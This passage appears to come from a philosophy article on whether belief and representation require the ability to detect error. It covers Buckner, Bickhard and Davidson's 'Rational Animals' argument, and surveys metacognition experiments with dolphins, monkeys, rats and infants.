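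Buckner thinks that the ravens merged two situations that look different, seeing another animal in the open and seeing it through a hole, because both gave them a chance to steal. On his account, they then applied what they already knew about being seen in the open to the peephole. This plausibly explains how they could draw a conclusion about something they had never experienced. But it is not clear that they were correcting a mistake. They had discovered a new way to get cheese, and nobody measured whether this surprised them. So the experiment supports the claim that ravens can extend a representation to new signs more than it supports the claim that prediction errors drive the change. Some sceptics also remain unconvinced that the birds represented seeing at all, although Buckner notes that a similar experiment with chimpanzees in 2016 had a similar outcome.

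### Is the theory circular?

On this theory, a state's content is what error correction leads towards, and an error is a failure to match that content. The theory would be circular if the creature had to know the content in order to detect the error. Buckner answers that the creature only has to compare the features it predicted with the features it found. The network can detect that the quacking is missing without any information about ducks as such or about where its learning will end.

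This is also why Buckner does not rely on teaching signals from outside. In *supervised learning*, a programmer gives the network the right answer for each example, perhaps by labelling some pictures "duck" and others "not a duck". The programmer must already be able to represent ducks, so a theory that used the labels to explain the network's content would assume what it was meant to explain.

Children do have teachers, and Buckner's daughter may have needed an adult to tell her that the animal was a tiger. The theory can allow for this if the adult's remark is one more thing that the child hears. She expected people to call the animal a cat, they called it something else, and she has to resolve the mismatch through her own learning. A programmer's label, by contrast, sets the network's error directly.

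On this theory, a state's content today depends on changes that might come years later, but this doesn't require the future to affect the present. A train leaving London can be the Edinburgh train because of the route it is on, even if it breaks down at York. Similarly, the creature's present learning mechanism and environment determine where its representations are heading, and present mismatches produce its error signals.

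Buckner argues that a single revision can easily be wrong, because what is correct depends on where revision is likely to become stable. The girl at the zoo might conclude that cats can be enormous and striped. She would then make worse predictions about the next cat she met, and would probably have to change her mind again. Buckner is replying to the objection that a creature could never revise its representations wrongly if the direction of revision decides what is correct.

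But a mistake could also be stable. For centuries many people counted whales as fish, and this caused them few surprises in everyday life. If ordinary experience would never have led them to separate the two, they seem to have made no mistake at Tier 3. Buckner accepts this kind of consequence, since he doesn't credit a creature with content that goes beyond the best discriminations it could learn to make. He could add that people have language and science, so their word "fish" may have had a Tier 4 content that excluded whales. That seems right, but it leaves less for Tier 3 to explain in the case of people.

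### Errors that the creature itself can detect

Bickhard, in *Interactivism*, also makes the detection of error central. He thinks other theories at best explain how an observer who knows both what a state represents and how things are could tell that the state is false. In his view, a good theory should also explain *system-detectable error*, which is error that the organism can discover for itself. He argues that if organisms could not detect their errors, they could not learn from them, and they plainly do.

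Bickhard concludes that Millikan and Dretske must be wrong because they make content depend on the history of evolution or learning, which no animal can consult to check what its states are supposed to represent. This inference is hasty. An animal that bites into something foul can learn to avoid it without comparing the content of its state with the facts, because the taste is enough to change its behaviour. Millikan and Dretske can therefore explain how animals learn from errors, but they do not explain how an animal could treat something as an error about the world, and not merely as a nasty taste.

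On Bickhard's account, representation begins when an animal has to choose between several things it could do. A frog might have two flies and a worm within reach while the shadow of a hawk passes over. Something inside the frog has to indicate which actions are possible, and such an indication can be false. If the frog flicks its tongue and the action does not go as indicated, the frog itself can register the failure. The indication was about what would happen next, so the frog does not need to step outside its own mind and compare its representations with the world.

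The frog can discover in this way that it has missed a fly. It may not be able to discover that it has swallowed a pellet instead, since the flick and the swallow may both have gone as it anticipated. That depends on whether the frog also anticipates something further, such as the feel of food in its stomach.

Bickhard requires only that the organism can detect such a failure. Buckner also requires that it be disposed to change so that the same error becomes less likely. This extra condition seems too strong. A man with severe amnesia might bite into a wax apple, put it down in disgust, forget it within ten minutes, and do the same every day. He would not become less likely to make the mistake, yet each time he surely takes the thing for an apple.

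Buckner can reply that his theory is about learning that works properly, and that the man's does not. But he then needs to say what working properly means. If it means doing what natural selection shaped the brain to do, as Millikan would say, the theory depends on the past after all. It would also lose an advantage of a purely forward-looking theory, on which the duplicate that lightning assembled in a swamp could have thoughts from its first moment, because it would correct its mistakes just as the original man would.

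### Conditioning with more machinery

A critic could say that none of this goes beyond conditioning, since the Rescorla–Wagner rule also relies on prediction error. Buckner's network handles more features at once, but its error signal may still be only a number that learning reduces. Perhaps only the theorist, not the network, regards that number as evidence of misrepresentation.

Part of the reply is that the network changes how it groups cues, whereas the simple rule only strengthens or weakens the link between a cue and an outcome. Regrouping is how the ravens could apply what they knew to a peephole without being rewarded for it. But a network could regroup cues without being sensitive to truth or falsity.

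Bielecka and Miłkowski address this problem with the example of James Watt's governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. Two weights spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which closes a valve and slows the engine. The governor responds to a discrepancy between the engine's speed and the right speed, but not to whether its measurement is accurate. If the belt that turns the weights slipped, they would spin too slowly, and the governor would open the valve while the engine was already racing. A more advanced device could compare two independent measurements of speed and adjust when they disagreed. Bielecka and Miłkowski hold that detecting a discrepancy is relevant to representation only if something later in the system responds to accuracy in this way. They defended a similar view in *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, where the test is whether a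 creature's information is coherent.

This improves on the simple rule, and many animals probably pass the test. A raven that hears a rival next door can look through a window to see whether one is there. But it would be easy to build a device with two speedometers and a circuit that responds when they differ, and few people would say it understood that one of its readings was false. The device registers a conflict and corrects for it, but to recognise an error it would have to represent the earlier reading as a reading and as mistaken.

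Buckner explicitly places the ability to consider one's own representational failures at Tier 4, and does not claim that Tier 3 creatures have it. On his theory, a child can mean *cat*, and be wrong about a tiger, before she can think that she was wrong. Bielecka and Miłkowski likewise reject Davidson's requirement that a creature recognise its error to be truly in error, pointing out that even solitary animals learn from their mistakes. Davidson could accept that these animals learn and still deny that what they learn is a belief, but he would need to explain why the ability to correct a mistake is not enough.

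## Davidson's argument that belief requires the concept of error

Davidson thought that the ability to correct a mistake was not enough for belief, because a creature can correct its mistakes without ever being mistaken from its own point of view. In "The Problem of Objectivity", reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he imagined designing a robot to survive in hostile country, able to move about, collect energy, defend itself and learn to tell one stimulus from another. Such a robot could go wrong, perhaps by fleeing from a bush that looks like an enemy, and could learn to stop doing so. But for Davidson these would be mistakes only from our point of view, because we designed the robot for our own purposes. Similarly, when an earthworm eats poison, the poison triggers eating, but the worm has not mistaken it for food.

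On Davidson's view, the robot and the worm lack the *concept of error*, a grasp of the difference between how things seem and how they are. A believer must have this concept but need not use it every time it believes something. So Davidson requires believers to be able to recognise an error, even if they miss most of the errors they make.

### The argument in outline

In *Thought and talk* (1975), Davidson argued that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it can interpret what another creature says. Many readers were not persuaded, as he later acknowledged, and he tried a different approach in "Rational Animals" (1982), which appears in Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). The argument is about *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. It has three premises:

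1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief, that is, the concept of a state that may be true or false.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes, so it cannot believe that the vet is at the door, fear the vet or want its dinner. Davidson did not claim to have proved this, and he put the word "argument" in inverted commas when he introduced it. He also did not think that thinking is a kind of silent speech, or that people can think only what they can put into words, and he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures that have no thoughts.

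Few critics dispute that the other attitudes depend on belief. Davidson pointed out that a man who wonders whether a gun is loaded must believe other things, such as that a gun is a weapon and a solid object that lasts for some time, or he would not be wondering about a gun. The dispute is over whether believers need the concept of belief, and whether that concept requires language.

### A dog barks up the wrong tree

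The American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog that chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog does not see this, and stands with its paws on the oak, barking up into the branches. Malcolm held that anyone watching could rightly say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson first asked what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight and also the one the cat climbed last time. A person could believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree in sight, because she might not know how old the trees are. It is hard to say which of these the dog believes, or what would settle the question. One could try to avoid the problem by saying only that the dog believes *of* that tree that the cat went up it. But Davidson replied that the dog must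 still think of the tree in some way. If the dog thinks of it as a tree, it should have some general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. He thought that any starting point would soon lead to beliefs that nobody would know how to look for in a dog.

This makes it doubtful that the dog has the belief a person would express with the same words, but it does not follow that the dog has no belief. It might think of the oak as a thing that cats go up and dogs cannot, and a few expectations about cats, climbing and smells might be enough for that. English may have no word for this way of thinking of the tree, but that could just be a gap in English vocabulary. Davidson himself conceded that these considerations suggest only that there cannot be *much* thought without language. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* similarly allows animals simple thoughts, while treating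 questions about what a dog's belief could be as a valuable guide to how far thought depends on language.

People also explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and the explanations often work. Davidson answered with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might explain its movements by saying that it wanted to destroy an aircraft and believed that turning left would help. This might be the best explanation available to him, and he might be justified in accepting it, but he would be wrong. The missile moves as it does because the people who built it had that desire and belief.

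Davidson admitted that a dog's behaviour is far more varied than a missile's and more like a person's, and that there is often no better way to explain it than by attributing beliefs to the dog. The missile example shows only that an explanation can be useful even when it attributes beliefs to something that has none. To show that people make this mistake about dogs, Davidson also needed a condition that every believer meets and dogs do not.

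### Surprise and the coin

The woman with the empty pocket is based on Davidson's example in which he is surprised to find no coin in his own pocket. Davidson holds that to be surprised, he must be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, and so believe that his earlier belief was false. Being startled doesn't require this, since it can happen to a creature with no beliefs, and neither does simply believing that there is a coin and then ceasing to believe it. The belief that his earlier belief was false is a belief about a belief, which he could not have without the concept of belief.

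Davidson then claimed more generally that having any one belief requires a large stock of beliefs, and that no creature could have such a stock without being open to surprises that involve judging that one was wrong. He concluded that being open to such surprise is both necessary and sufficient for having thoughts at all. He did not think that people are always aware of their beliefs, and although he was inclined to think that every surprise involves a judgement that one was wrong, he did not insist on it.

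Davidson borrowed another example from the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a kind of superdog from another planet, who hatches on Earth and grows up alone while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and hammers it, but it will not bend. He tries more slowly and fails again. He paces, then sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and piles wood on his fire. This time the metal bends, and Arthur cooks himself a meal.

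Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that *if* Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them, but thought that Weiss had assumed the answer in describing Arthur's movements. Arthur is still an awkward case for Davidson. He has no language and has never met another creature, so if he is surprised in the full sense, the concept of belief does not require language. Davidson has to say that Arthur met an obstacle and eventually tried more heat, without ever thinking that he had been wrong about the metal. That is possible, but it is hard to explain why Arthur sat still for fifteen minutes unless he was thinking about something.

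### Why the concept of belief might need language

Davidson's earlier reason for linking belief to language came from how people interpret each other. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, illustrates this with a speaker whose language nobody else knows. If he says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, an interpreter can begin by assuming that he sees the rabbit too and is talking about it. If he says "Gavagai" one evening when a cat runs past, the interpreter could decide that the word also covers cats, but it may make more sense to conclude that he mistook the cat for a rabbit. Davidson wrote that "Error is what gives belief its point," and the interpreter needs the concept of belief here because what the speaker holds true now differs from what is true.

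Ellis objects that Davidson never justified his assumption that what an interpreter has to do reveals what belief is. A simpler difficulty is that the example shows one use for the concept of belief, but the concept could have others. A woman living alone on an island might use it to keep track of how often she had been wrong about the weather.

In "Rational Animals" Davidson drew an analogy with *triangulation*, the method by which surveyors measure distances. Someone bolted to the ground can tell in which direction a tree lies, but cannot work out how far away it is. Someone who can move might see the tree straight ahead and walk a base line of 100 metres at right angles to that direction. If the tree then lies at 45 degrees to the base line, it is 100 metres from where she started. Davidson thought that the idea of an objective world similarly needs a second viewpoint. Two creatures respond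 to the same object and to each other's responses, and language forms the base line between them.

The second creature is supposed to help in two ways. The first is with the distality problem, the question of which cause a response is about. If a child and her father both say "dog" in response to the same thing, that thing must affect them both, and the two causal chains meet at the dog.

The other way concerns right and wrong responses. Murphy illustrates it in *Donald Davidson* with two monkeys. Each screams when it sees a lion, and each has learned to climb a tree when the other screams. One day, in poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a response that does not fit its object. A monkey living alone might fail to climb and have an unpleasant experience, but it would have nothing to compare its response with.

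Davidson thought such monkeys would need to communicate in the full sense before they could understand error. Two people who disagree about whether a car is blue must have the same car in mind and understand that they cannot both be right, so people who can talk to each other have the concept of objective truth. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that this was the only way to acquire the concept, but he had no idea what another way would be.

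Davidson argued in 1995 that a solitary creature could not get the idea of error from its own surprises, because only a creature that already has the concept of truth can be surprised. This reason holds if surprise always includes the thought that one was wrong. But it does not rule out that a creature could start with something simpler, such as the jolt of stepping onto a stair that isn't there, and get the idea of error from that.

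### Computers that answer in English

Triangulation also shaped what Davidson thought about machines. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, and the computer does well if the interrogator often takes it for the woman. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson observed that anything can take this test, and that even a silent pebble might pass for an especially uncooperative woman. In his version, the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it thinks.

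Suppose the object answers every question in sensible English. Davidson accepted that thought must be responsible for such answers, but it might be somebody else's thought. A programmer who understands English could have given the object only rules for connecting words with other words. The answers would then have a meaning, but the object would not mean anything by them. To find out whether it does, the interrogator would have to see how its words are connected with things, for example by watching what it says when a dog comes into the room. The test must therefore include the object, the interrogator and a world they can both respond to.

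Davidson held that thinking requires a history of learning from contact with things, so even the right responses to dogs would not be enough for thinking about them. He described a man who has never met a dog but has met many "cogs", a different kind of animal that looks exactly like a dog. When this man says "dog" he means cogs, so he makes a mistake the first time he calls a real dog by that name. A computer with a camera might print "That's a dog" in front of dogs although it has never encountered one before, and Davidson saw no reason to think that the computer would mean anything by it. In "Representation and Interpretation", published in the same year, he accepted that the swamp duplicate would therefore have no thoughts. His position is close to Dretske's, although Davidson required much more than learning.

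Davidson also held that having a belief requires having many other thoughts. His example was a computer that stores the information that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. A traveller can learn this from the computer, but the computer does not know it, because it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Similarly, a chess computer does not really want to win unless it has some idea of what winning is in general and has other desires that compete with this one. Davidson thought that engineers could in principle supply what was missing. Until they had supplied most of it, he would say that the information was represented in the computer, but not that the computer had the information.

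Davidson did not think that being a machine was itself an obstacle to thought. He wrote that if he discovered Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers, and he would not be greatly surprised. Even reconstituted orange juice would do, he said, if it could do what the materials in a human body do. He thought a machine's shape and abilities mattered more than Turing had supposed, because a machine that could not respond to the things people respond to would be hard to interpret. But he treated thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

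These two essays say little about the concept of error, but the survival robot shows that Davidson still required it. The robot has a body, senses and an ability to learn, and he denied that it thinks. Someone who rejects this requirement could still agree with him that a machine's words must be connected with things, and that it cannot have one belief without many others. (Whether present language models meet these conditions is a separate question.)

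### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Ordinary surprise may require less than Davidson supposed. Imagine a dog whose bowl is always by the back door. One morning the bowl is not there, and the dog stops, sniffs the floor where it should be, and goes to search the kitchen. The dog expected the bowl, something in it registered the mismatch, and it now expects to find the bowl somewhere else. This explanation does not require the dog to think about what it had expected.

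The dog's reaction depends on what it expected and leads to a sensible search. Davidson might say that the dog is only startled, but a loud bang startles almost anyone, whatever they were expecting. The dog's reaction seems to fall somewhere between being startled and recognising a mistake, and Davidson's distinction leaves out this possibility, which causes trouble for his argument. If "surprise" covers the dog's reaction, then perhaps every believer can be surprised, but surprise does not require the concept of belief. If it covers only the thought that one was wrong, then it does require the concept, but it is no longer obvious that every believer must be capable of surprise.

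Davidson may have inferred from the fact that beliefs can be false that believers must understand this. Such an inference is not generally valid, since a three-year-old can produce both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences without having the concept of grammar. Malcolm drew a similar distinction for belief. He said that the dog *thinks* the cat went up the oak but does not *have the thought* that it did, because that would require the dog to be aware of its own awareness. In his view, only having the thought requires language.

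Davidson argued that to believe something is food is to classify it as food, and that classifying is more than responding in a certain way. Otherwise, sunflowers would have the concepts of day and night. He thought that a classification, unlike a mere response, can be wrong from the creature's own point of view, not only an observer's. He concluded that a creature with beliefs must have some idea of getting things right or wrong.

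This is convincing for sunflowers and earthworms, but an error can matter to the creature itself in other ways. On Buckner's account, a bird that pecks at a bead is wrong by a standard that its own learning would lead it to meet. On Bickhard's, an animal can detect that an action has not gone as it anticipated. In both cases the standard is not only an observer's, and the animal does not need the concept of error. Davidson could insist that a standard is the creature's own only if the creature understands it as a standard, but this is very close to what he was trying to prove. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) calls his defence of this premise, and of the claim that the concept of belief requires language, "overly compressed and unconvincing". It also finds that a later attempt by the philosopher Roger Fellows to support them fails.

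Another worry is that Davidson's requirement leads to an infinite regress. The woman's belief that she was wrong about the coin is itself a belief, so if each belief needed a further belief about it, she would need infinitely many. Davidson avoids this because he requires only that a believer have the concept of belief and some beliefs that use it. But it does follow that nobody can acquire beliefs first and the concept afterwards; they have to acquire both together.

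Davidson's claim that belief requires the concept of error is hard to accept in the case of small children. In a common version of the *false-belief test*, a child hears about a boy who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer, and the child has to say where the boy will look for it. Most three-year-olds say the drawer, and children usually begin to give the right answer at about four. Yet a child of two or three may say "I think the ball is under the bed" and crawl under the bed to get it. It would be strange to deny that she believes the ball is there.

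A defender of Davidson could reply that the test is about somebody else's mistake, and that a child may understand her own mistakes earlier. Davidson also accepted that there are borderline cases. He wrote in the introduction to his 2001 collection that we have no vocabulary for describing the early stages in a child's development from having no thoughts to having them. This is a reasonable view of children, but if a child can be partway to having beliefs before she has the concept of belief, it is hard to see why a dog could not be too.

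### Does the concept of belief need language?

The analogy with surveying does not obviously support Davidson. A surveyor who walks 100 metres and looks again has triangulated alone. A solitary animal can also compare two views of the same thing, by touching an object it has seen or by looking again in better light. If a stick looks like a snake at dusk and like a stick at dawn, the animal has two responses to one object and some reason to trust the second more.

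Davidson could say that such an animal merely has two different responses, and nothing makes either of them a mistake. But the same is true of the two monkeys. If one responds as if to a lion and the other as if to a gazelle, the difference doesn't show which is wrong. A third monkey would add another response, and all three could be wrong. The lion's presence shows which monkey was mistaken, and a monkey on its own can find out about the lion too.

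The American philosopher Adina Roskies raises two other doubts. First, two creatures could respond to an object and to each other by acting together, for example by hunting a deer, and it is unclear why they would also have to speak. Second, each creature is part of the world outside the other. A creature with no idea of a world independent of itself cannot treat the other as having a separate point of view, so triangulation seems to require the idea it was meant to explain.

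These objections do not show that any animal without language has the concept of belief. People learn a great deal about error from being contradicted, and perhaps no creature has ever acquired the concept of belief in any other way, but showing this would require evidence about how minds develop.

### Stronger and weaker readings

Davidson used "the concept of belief" loosely, which makes his argument harder to assess. Roskies distinguishes three main readings of the phrase and argues that Davidson's reasoning fails on each. In Roskies's view, the premises can all seem true only if the phrase changes meaning from one to the next, and then the conclusion does not follow.

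On the strongest reading, having the concept of belief means understanding that someone can have a false belief and act on it, which is what the false-belief test measures. Davidson's argument then fails whether children acquire this understanding at about four or in infancy. If they acquire it at about four, they have beliefs for some years before they have the concept, so believers do not need it. Some psychologists think that where infants look shows that they understand false belief long before they can talk. If so, children are no longer a counterexample to the claim that believers need the concept, but they are a counterexample to the claim that the concept requires language.

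On the weakest reading, having the concept of belief means only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks Davidson probably meant this, since he treated the concepts of belief and objective truth as almost the same. The claim that believers need the concept of belief is more plausible on this reading, but Roskies argues that infants and monkeys already have the concept in this sense, because they look longer at events they did not expect.

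This last step seems too quick. Roskies suggests that it may be enough for an infant to compare what she expected with what she sees, and to give more weight to what she sees. An animal that follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule does this by subtracting one number from another. It registers an error, but it need not understand that the world can differ from how it takes it to be. Davidson could therefore accept all the results about looking times and still deny that infants and monkeys are surprised in his sense. He would then have to say what behaviour would count as surprise in a creature that cannot talk. If nothing could count, he would be assuming that the concept needs language.

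On the intermediate reading, having the concept means being able to attribute states of mind to oneself or others. If attributing states such as seeing is enough, then chimpanzees that take account of what a rival can see may well have the concept without language. Roskies finds no compelling evidence that any nonhuman animal can attribute beliefs as such, and allows that doing so might require language. But if the concept requires that ability, it is unclear why every believer should need it, since an animal that never considered what anyone else believed could still have beliefs about where the water was.

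So the more demanding the concept of belief is, the more likely it is to require language, but the less likely it is that every believer needs it. Davidson needs a reading of the concept on which both claims are true. The best candidate may be the ability to think of one's own belief as mistaken, as the woman does when she finds her pocket empty. This requires more than registering a mismatch, but it doesn't require any understanding of other people. Whether it requires language is an open question. But the dog that searches for its bowl seems to have beliefs whether or not it can think of them as mistaken.

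In a commentary on Roskies, Pompe-Alama agrees that Davidson's argument fails and suggests that people overrate the role of language in thought because, when they pay attention to their own thinking, they notice the part that is in words. Pompe-Alama recommends studying the mechanisms that produce thoughts first and then asking what language adds to them. The explanation does not fit Davidson very well, because he denied that thinking is a verbal activity and argued mainly from how people understand each other. The recommendation is still good, because two animals might behave in the same way when something unexpected happens, one because of a simple error signal and the other because it has some representation of what it had expected, and studying the mechanisms could tell these cases apart.

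### Beliefs that a person can answer for

These objections do not refute a weaker claim. Suppose a witness tells a court that the car she saw was blue. A barrister shows her that under the orange street lamps in that road, a green car looks much the same as a blue one. She thinks about it and says she may have been wrong. She has treated her belief as something that needs support, found the support weaker than she thought, and taken back what she said.

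Malcolm's dog may have a good reason to bark at the oak, because the cat was running straight towards it, and the dog may wander off if the cat does not appear. But the dog cannot ask whether its reason was a good one, because it would have to consider that it might have the reason and still be wrong about the cat. So the practice of giving, examining and withdrawing reasons seems to require the concept of error, even if belief does not. Roskies likewise allows that a richer kind of rationality may depend on being able to think of oneself as a believer, but sees no clear argument that belief itself does.

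This claim is about what someone is able to do. The landlord who explains away every student who pays on time could recognise his mistake, and others can reasonably blame him for failing to. Nobody would blame the dog in this way for barking at the oak. This difference is important and may be part of what Davidson meant when he said that having propositional attitudes makes a creature rational. But it can be a difference in what a creature does with its beliefs. The claim does not show that the witness's belief about the car is a different kind of state from the dog's belief about the cat, as Marcus would hold.

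It is also less clear that this ability depends on language. The witness needs language to answer the barrister, but she might have had the same doubt alone in the road, looked up at the lamp and gone closer to the car. An animal without language might do something similar. If it held back or looked again when its own judgement was likely to be wrong, before anything had corrected it, that would be better evidence of the ability than a reaction to something unexpected. A simple error signal could produce such a reaction, so the reaction alone would not be enough.

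## Experiments on animals and infants noticing their own errors

A bottlenose dolphin called Natua learned to touch one paddle when he heard a high tone and another when he heard a low one. The high tone was always 2,100 hertz, and the low tones ranged from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz. A third paddle let him skip the trial and go on to an easy one. Smith and others published this experiment in 1995, and Smith, Jackson and Church (2019) look back on it in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*. Natua began to confuse the tones at about 2,080 hertz, and he used the third paddle most around that pitch. On those trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head and worked his jaw. Observers who did not know which tone had sounded rated how hesitant he seemed, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch much as his use of the third paddle did. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)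 show subtle signs of uncertainty*, found something similar in three chimpanzees, whose hands wavered more often over harder choices on a touch screen.

Before Natua found out whether he was wrong, he had an internal state that varied with how likely he was to be wrong. Psychologists call such a state *confidence*. It is a further ability beyond registering an error, which an animal can do merely by responding to an unexpected outcome. But confidence may not amount to recognising an error, because Natua could have had it without representing his own judgement.

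### Monkeys that can decline a test

Critics replied that Natua might have learned to treat tones near 2,080 hertz as a third kind of tone, with the third paddle as the best response, because they had often led to mistakes and seldom to a reward. In that case, he might not have been responding to his own uncertainty. Smith and colleagues answer that he was most uncertain at about 2,085 hertz, roughly an eighth of a semitone below the high tone, and could hardly have heard that as a separate kind. They compare him to someone in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing but does not hear a third kind of sound, halfway between ringing and running water. This answers the critics well, but the person in the shower can wonder about the phone without thinking about her own mind, and perhaps Natua could wonder about the tone in the same way.

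Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested memory in two monkeys. Each monkey saw a picture, and the test was to pick it out from several others after a delay. The monkey could decline the test on two-thirds of the trials and had to take it on the rest. A correct answer earned a favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining always earned a less attractive food. The monkey chose before the test appeared, so it couldn't judge from anything on the screen how hard the test would be.

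Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 trials out of 100 and guesses among four pictures on the other 40. If it has to take every test, it will get about 70 right, 60 from memory and 10 by luck. If it declines tests at random, it will still get about 70 per cent of the tests it takes right. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will get all the tests it takes right. Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take, so their choices depended on the state of their memory.

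The monkeys might have been using the length of the delay to decide whether to take the test, since monkeys forget more as time passes. To check this, Hampton included some trials with no picture to remember. The monkeys declined the test far more often on these trials than after an equally long delay on trials with a picture.

Later experiments have supported the result. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, repeated the experiment with six monkeys and found that the ability carried over to new kinds of test. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys saw a series of pictures and then had to judge the order of two of them. Pictures that had been close together in the series were harder to order, and the monkeys declined more of those tests.

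### Rats that wait for a reward

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to indicate which of two mixed odours was stronger. In one version, the reward for a correct choice came after a delay, and a rat could give up waiting and start again. The rats waited longer when they were more likely to have chosen correctly.

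A simple calculation could produce this behaviour. Suppose that a rat should go left if odour A makes up more than 50 per cent of the mixture, and that its impression of the percentage can be wrong by up to 22 points either way. If the mixture is 70 per cent A, the rat's impression will be between 48 and 92. It will go the wrong way only if the impression is below 50, and the impression can be at most 2 points below. If the mixture is 55 per cent A, the impression will be between 33 and 77, so when the rat chooses wrongly its impression could be as much as 17 points below 50.

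If the rat's confidence is the distance between its impression and the boundary, it should be more confident about easy mixtures than about hard ones after correct choices, and less confident about easy mixtures than about hard ones after wrong choices. Kepecs and colleagues found that many neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired as models of this kind predict. A rat that had only learned how often each mixture led to a reward would be equally confident after right and wrong choices about the same mixture.

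The rat can therefore have some indication that it has chosen wrongly before it gets any outside feedback. But the calculation uses only its impression of the odour and the boundary, and Kepecs and colleagues describe the operations as relatively simple. The calculation does not obviously require the rat to represent its choice as a choice.

Other experiments suggest that confidence is partly separate from choice. When researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, the animals chose as accurately as before, but how long they waited became a worse guide to whether they were right. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports a similar result in monkeys after researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. In one of these experiments, the monkeys began to judge their confidence by how quickly they had responded when that region was disrupted.

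However, confidence may also come from the decision process itself. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes monkeys that judged which of two directions a field of dots was moving in and could sometimes take a smaller, certain reward instead. Neurons whose firing builds up as a monkey decides on a direction also predicted when it would take the certain reward. These monkeys may have been responding to weak evidence about the dots without separately assessing their own judgement.

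### The brain's response to a slip

People often know they have pressed the wrong key almost as soon as they press it. About a tenth of a second after such a slip, electrodes on the scalp pick up a dip in voltage, the *error-related negativity*, even if nobody has told the person about the mistake. One explanation is that the brain keeps processing what the person saw even after her finger has started to move, so it can compare the response she made with the one she should have made.

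When people consciously detect their error, a positive wave usually follows the dip. The wave may be closer to recognising an error, and the dip closer to registering one. But Goupil and Kouider (2016) point out in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* that this division is not entirely neat, because the dip does not occur when people make errors about things shown too briefly for them to see consciously.

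Goupil and Kouider looked for the dip in 12-month-old infants. A face appeared briefly on one side of a screen, and the infants tended to look towards it. After a delay, it came back on the same side, clearly visible. If the first face had appeared for long enough to see, infants who had looked the right way held their gaze longer than those who had looked the wrong way. The dip was also larger after a wrong look than after a right one. It came about 0.4 seconds after the look, much later than in adults. The researchers found no later positive wave, but the infants' frequent eye movements could have hidden one in the recordings.

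### Infants who change their minds

In another experiment by Goupil and Kouider, 29 infants aged 18 months watched someone hide a toy in one of two boxes. After 3 to 12 seconds, each infant pointed to a box and could then search inside it. The toy was in a pocket out of reach, so even an infant who had chosen correctly could not find it. The infants searched longer when they had chosen the right box, although they could not see that it was right.

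In a further experiment, 22 infants sometimes received a box they could not open. They could ask a parent to open it or reach for the other box. They were more likely to stick with their choice if it was right. An earlier study found that 20-month-olds also ask for help before choosing, in a way that helps them avoid some mistakes.

Perhaps the infants simply searched for longer when they remembered the toy's place well. Goupil and Kouider reply that memory fades, so on this explanation the infants should have searched less after longer delays, and they found no clear sign of this. But with only 29 infants they could easily have missed a modest effect. The simpler explanation also fits the other main result. After 3 seconds some infants probably remembered better than others, so those who chose correctly would tend to have stronger memories and search for longer. After longer delays the infants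 were close to guessing, so search times would differ little between right and wrong choices, as the researchers found.

*Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* describes a 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson in which 11-month-olds saw an object do something apparently impossible, such as pass through a wall or stay up without support. These infants then explored the object more than infants who had seen an ordinary event, and were more likely to learn something new about it. They tended to bang an object that had passed through a wall and drop one that had floated.

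What such surprise consists of is not always clear. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that infants may look longer at an impossible event partly because it looks unusual. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports no clear sign of a general response to unexpected events in the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds. However, visual novelty does not explain the banging and dropping well, since these seem to test the property that was in doubt.

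Infants can also learn from somebody else's surprise. Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, studied 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and looked at it before showing it to the infant. If she seemed unsurprised, the infants looked longer at a ball of the rarer colour than at one of the more common colour. If she seemed surprised, this difference disappeared or reversed, as though they now expected the rarer colour. This gives some support to Davidson's idea that other people help us to revise our view of the world, but these infants could hardly talk. They could also have changed their expectation without thinking that it had been wrong, a thought Davidson required for surprise.

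### Carruthers on risk and curiosity

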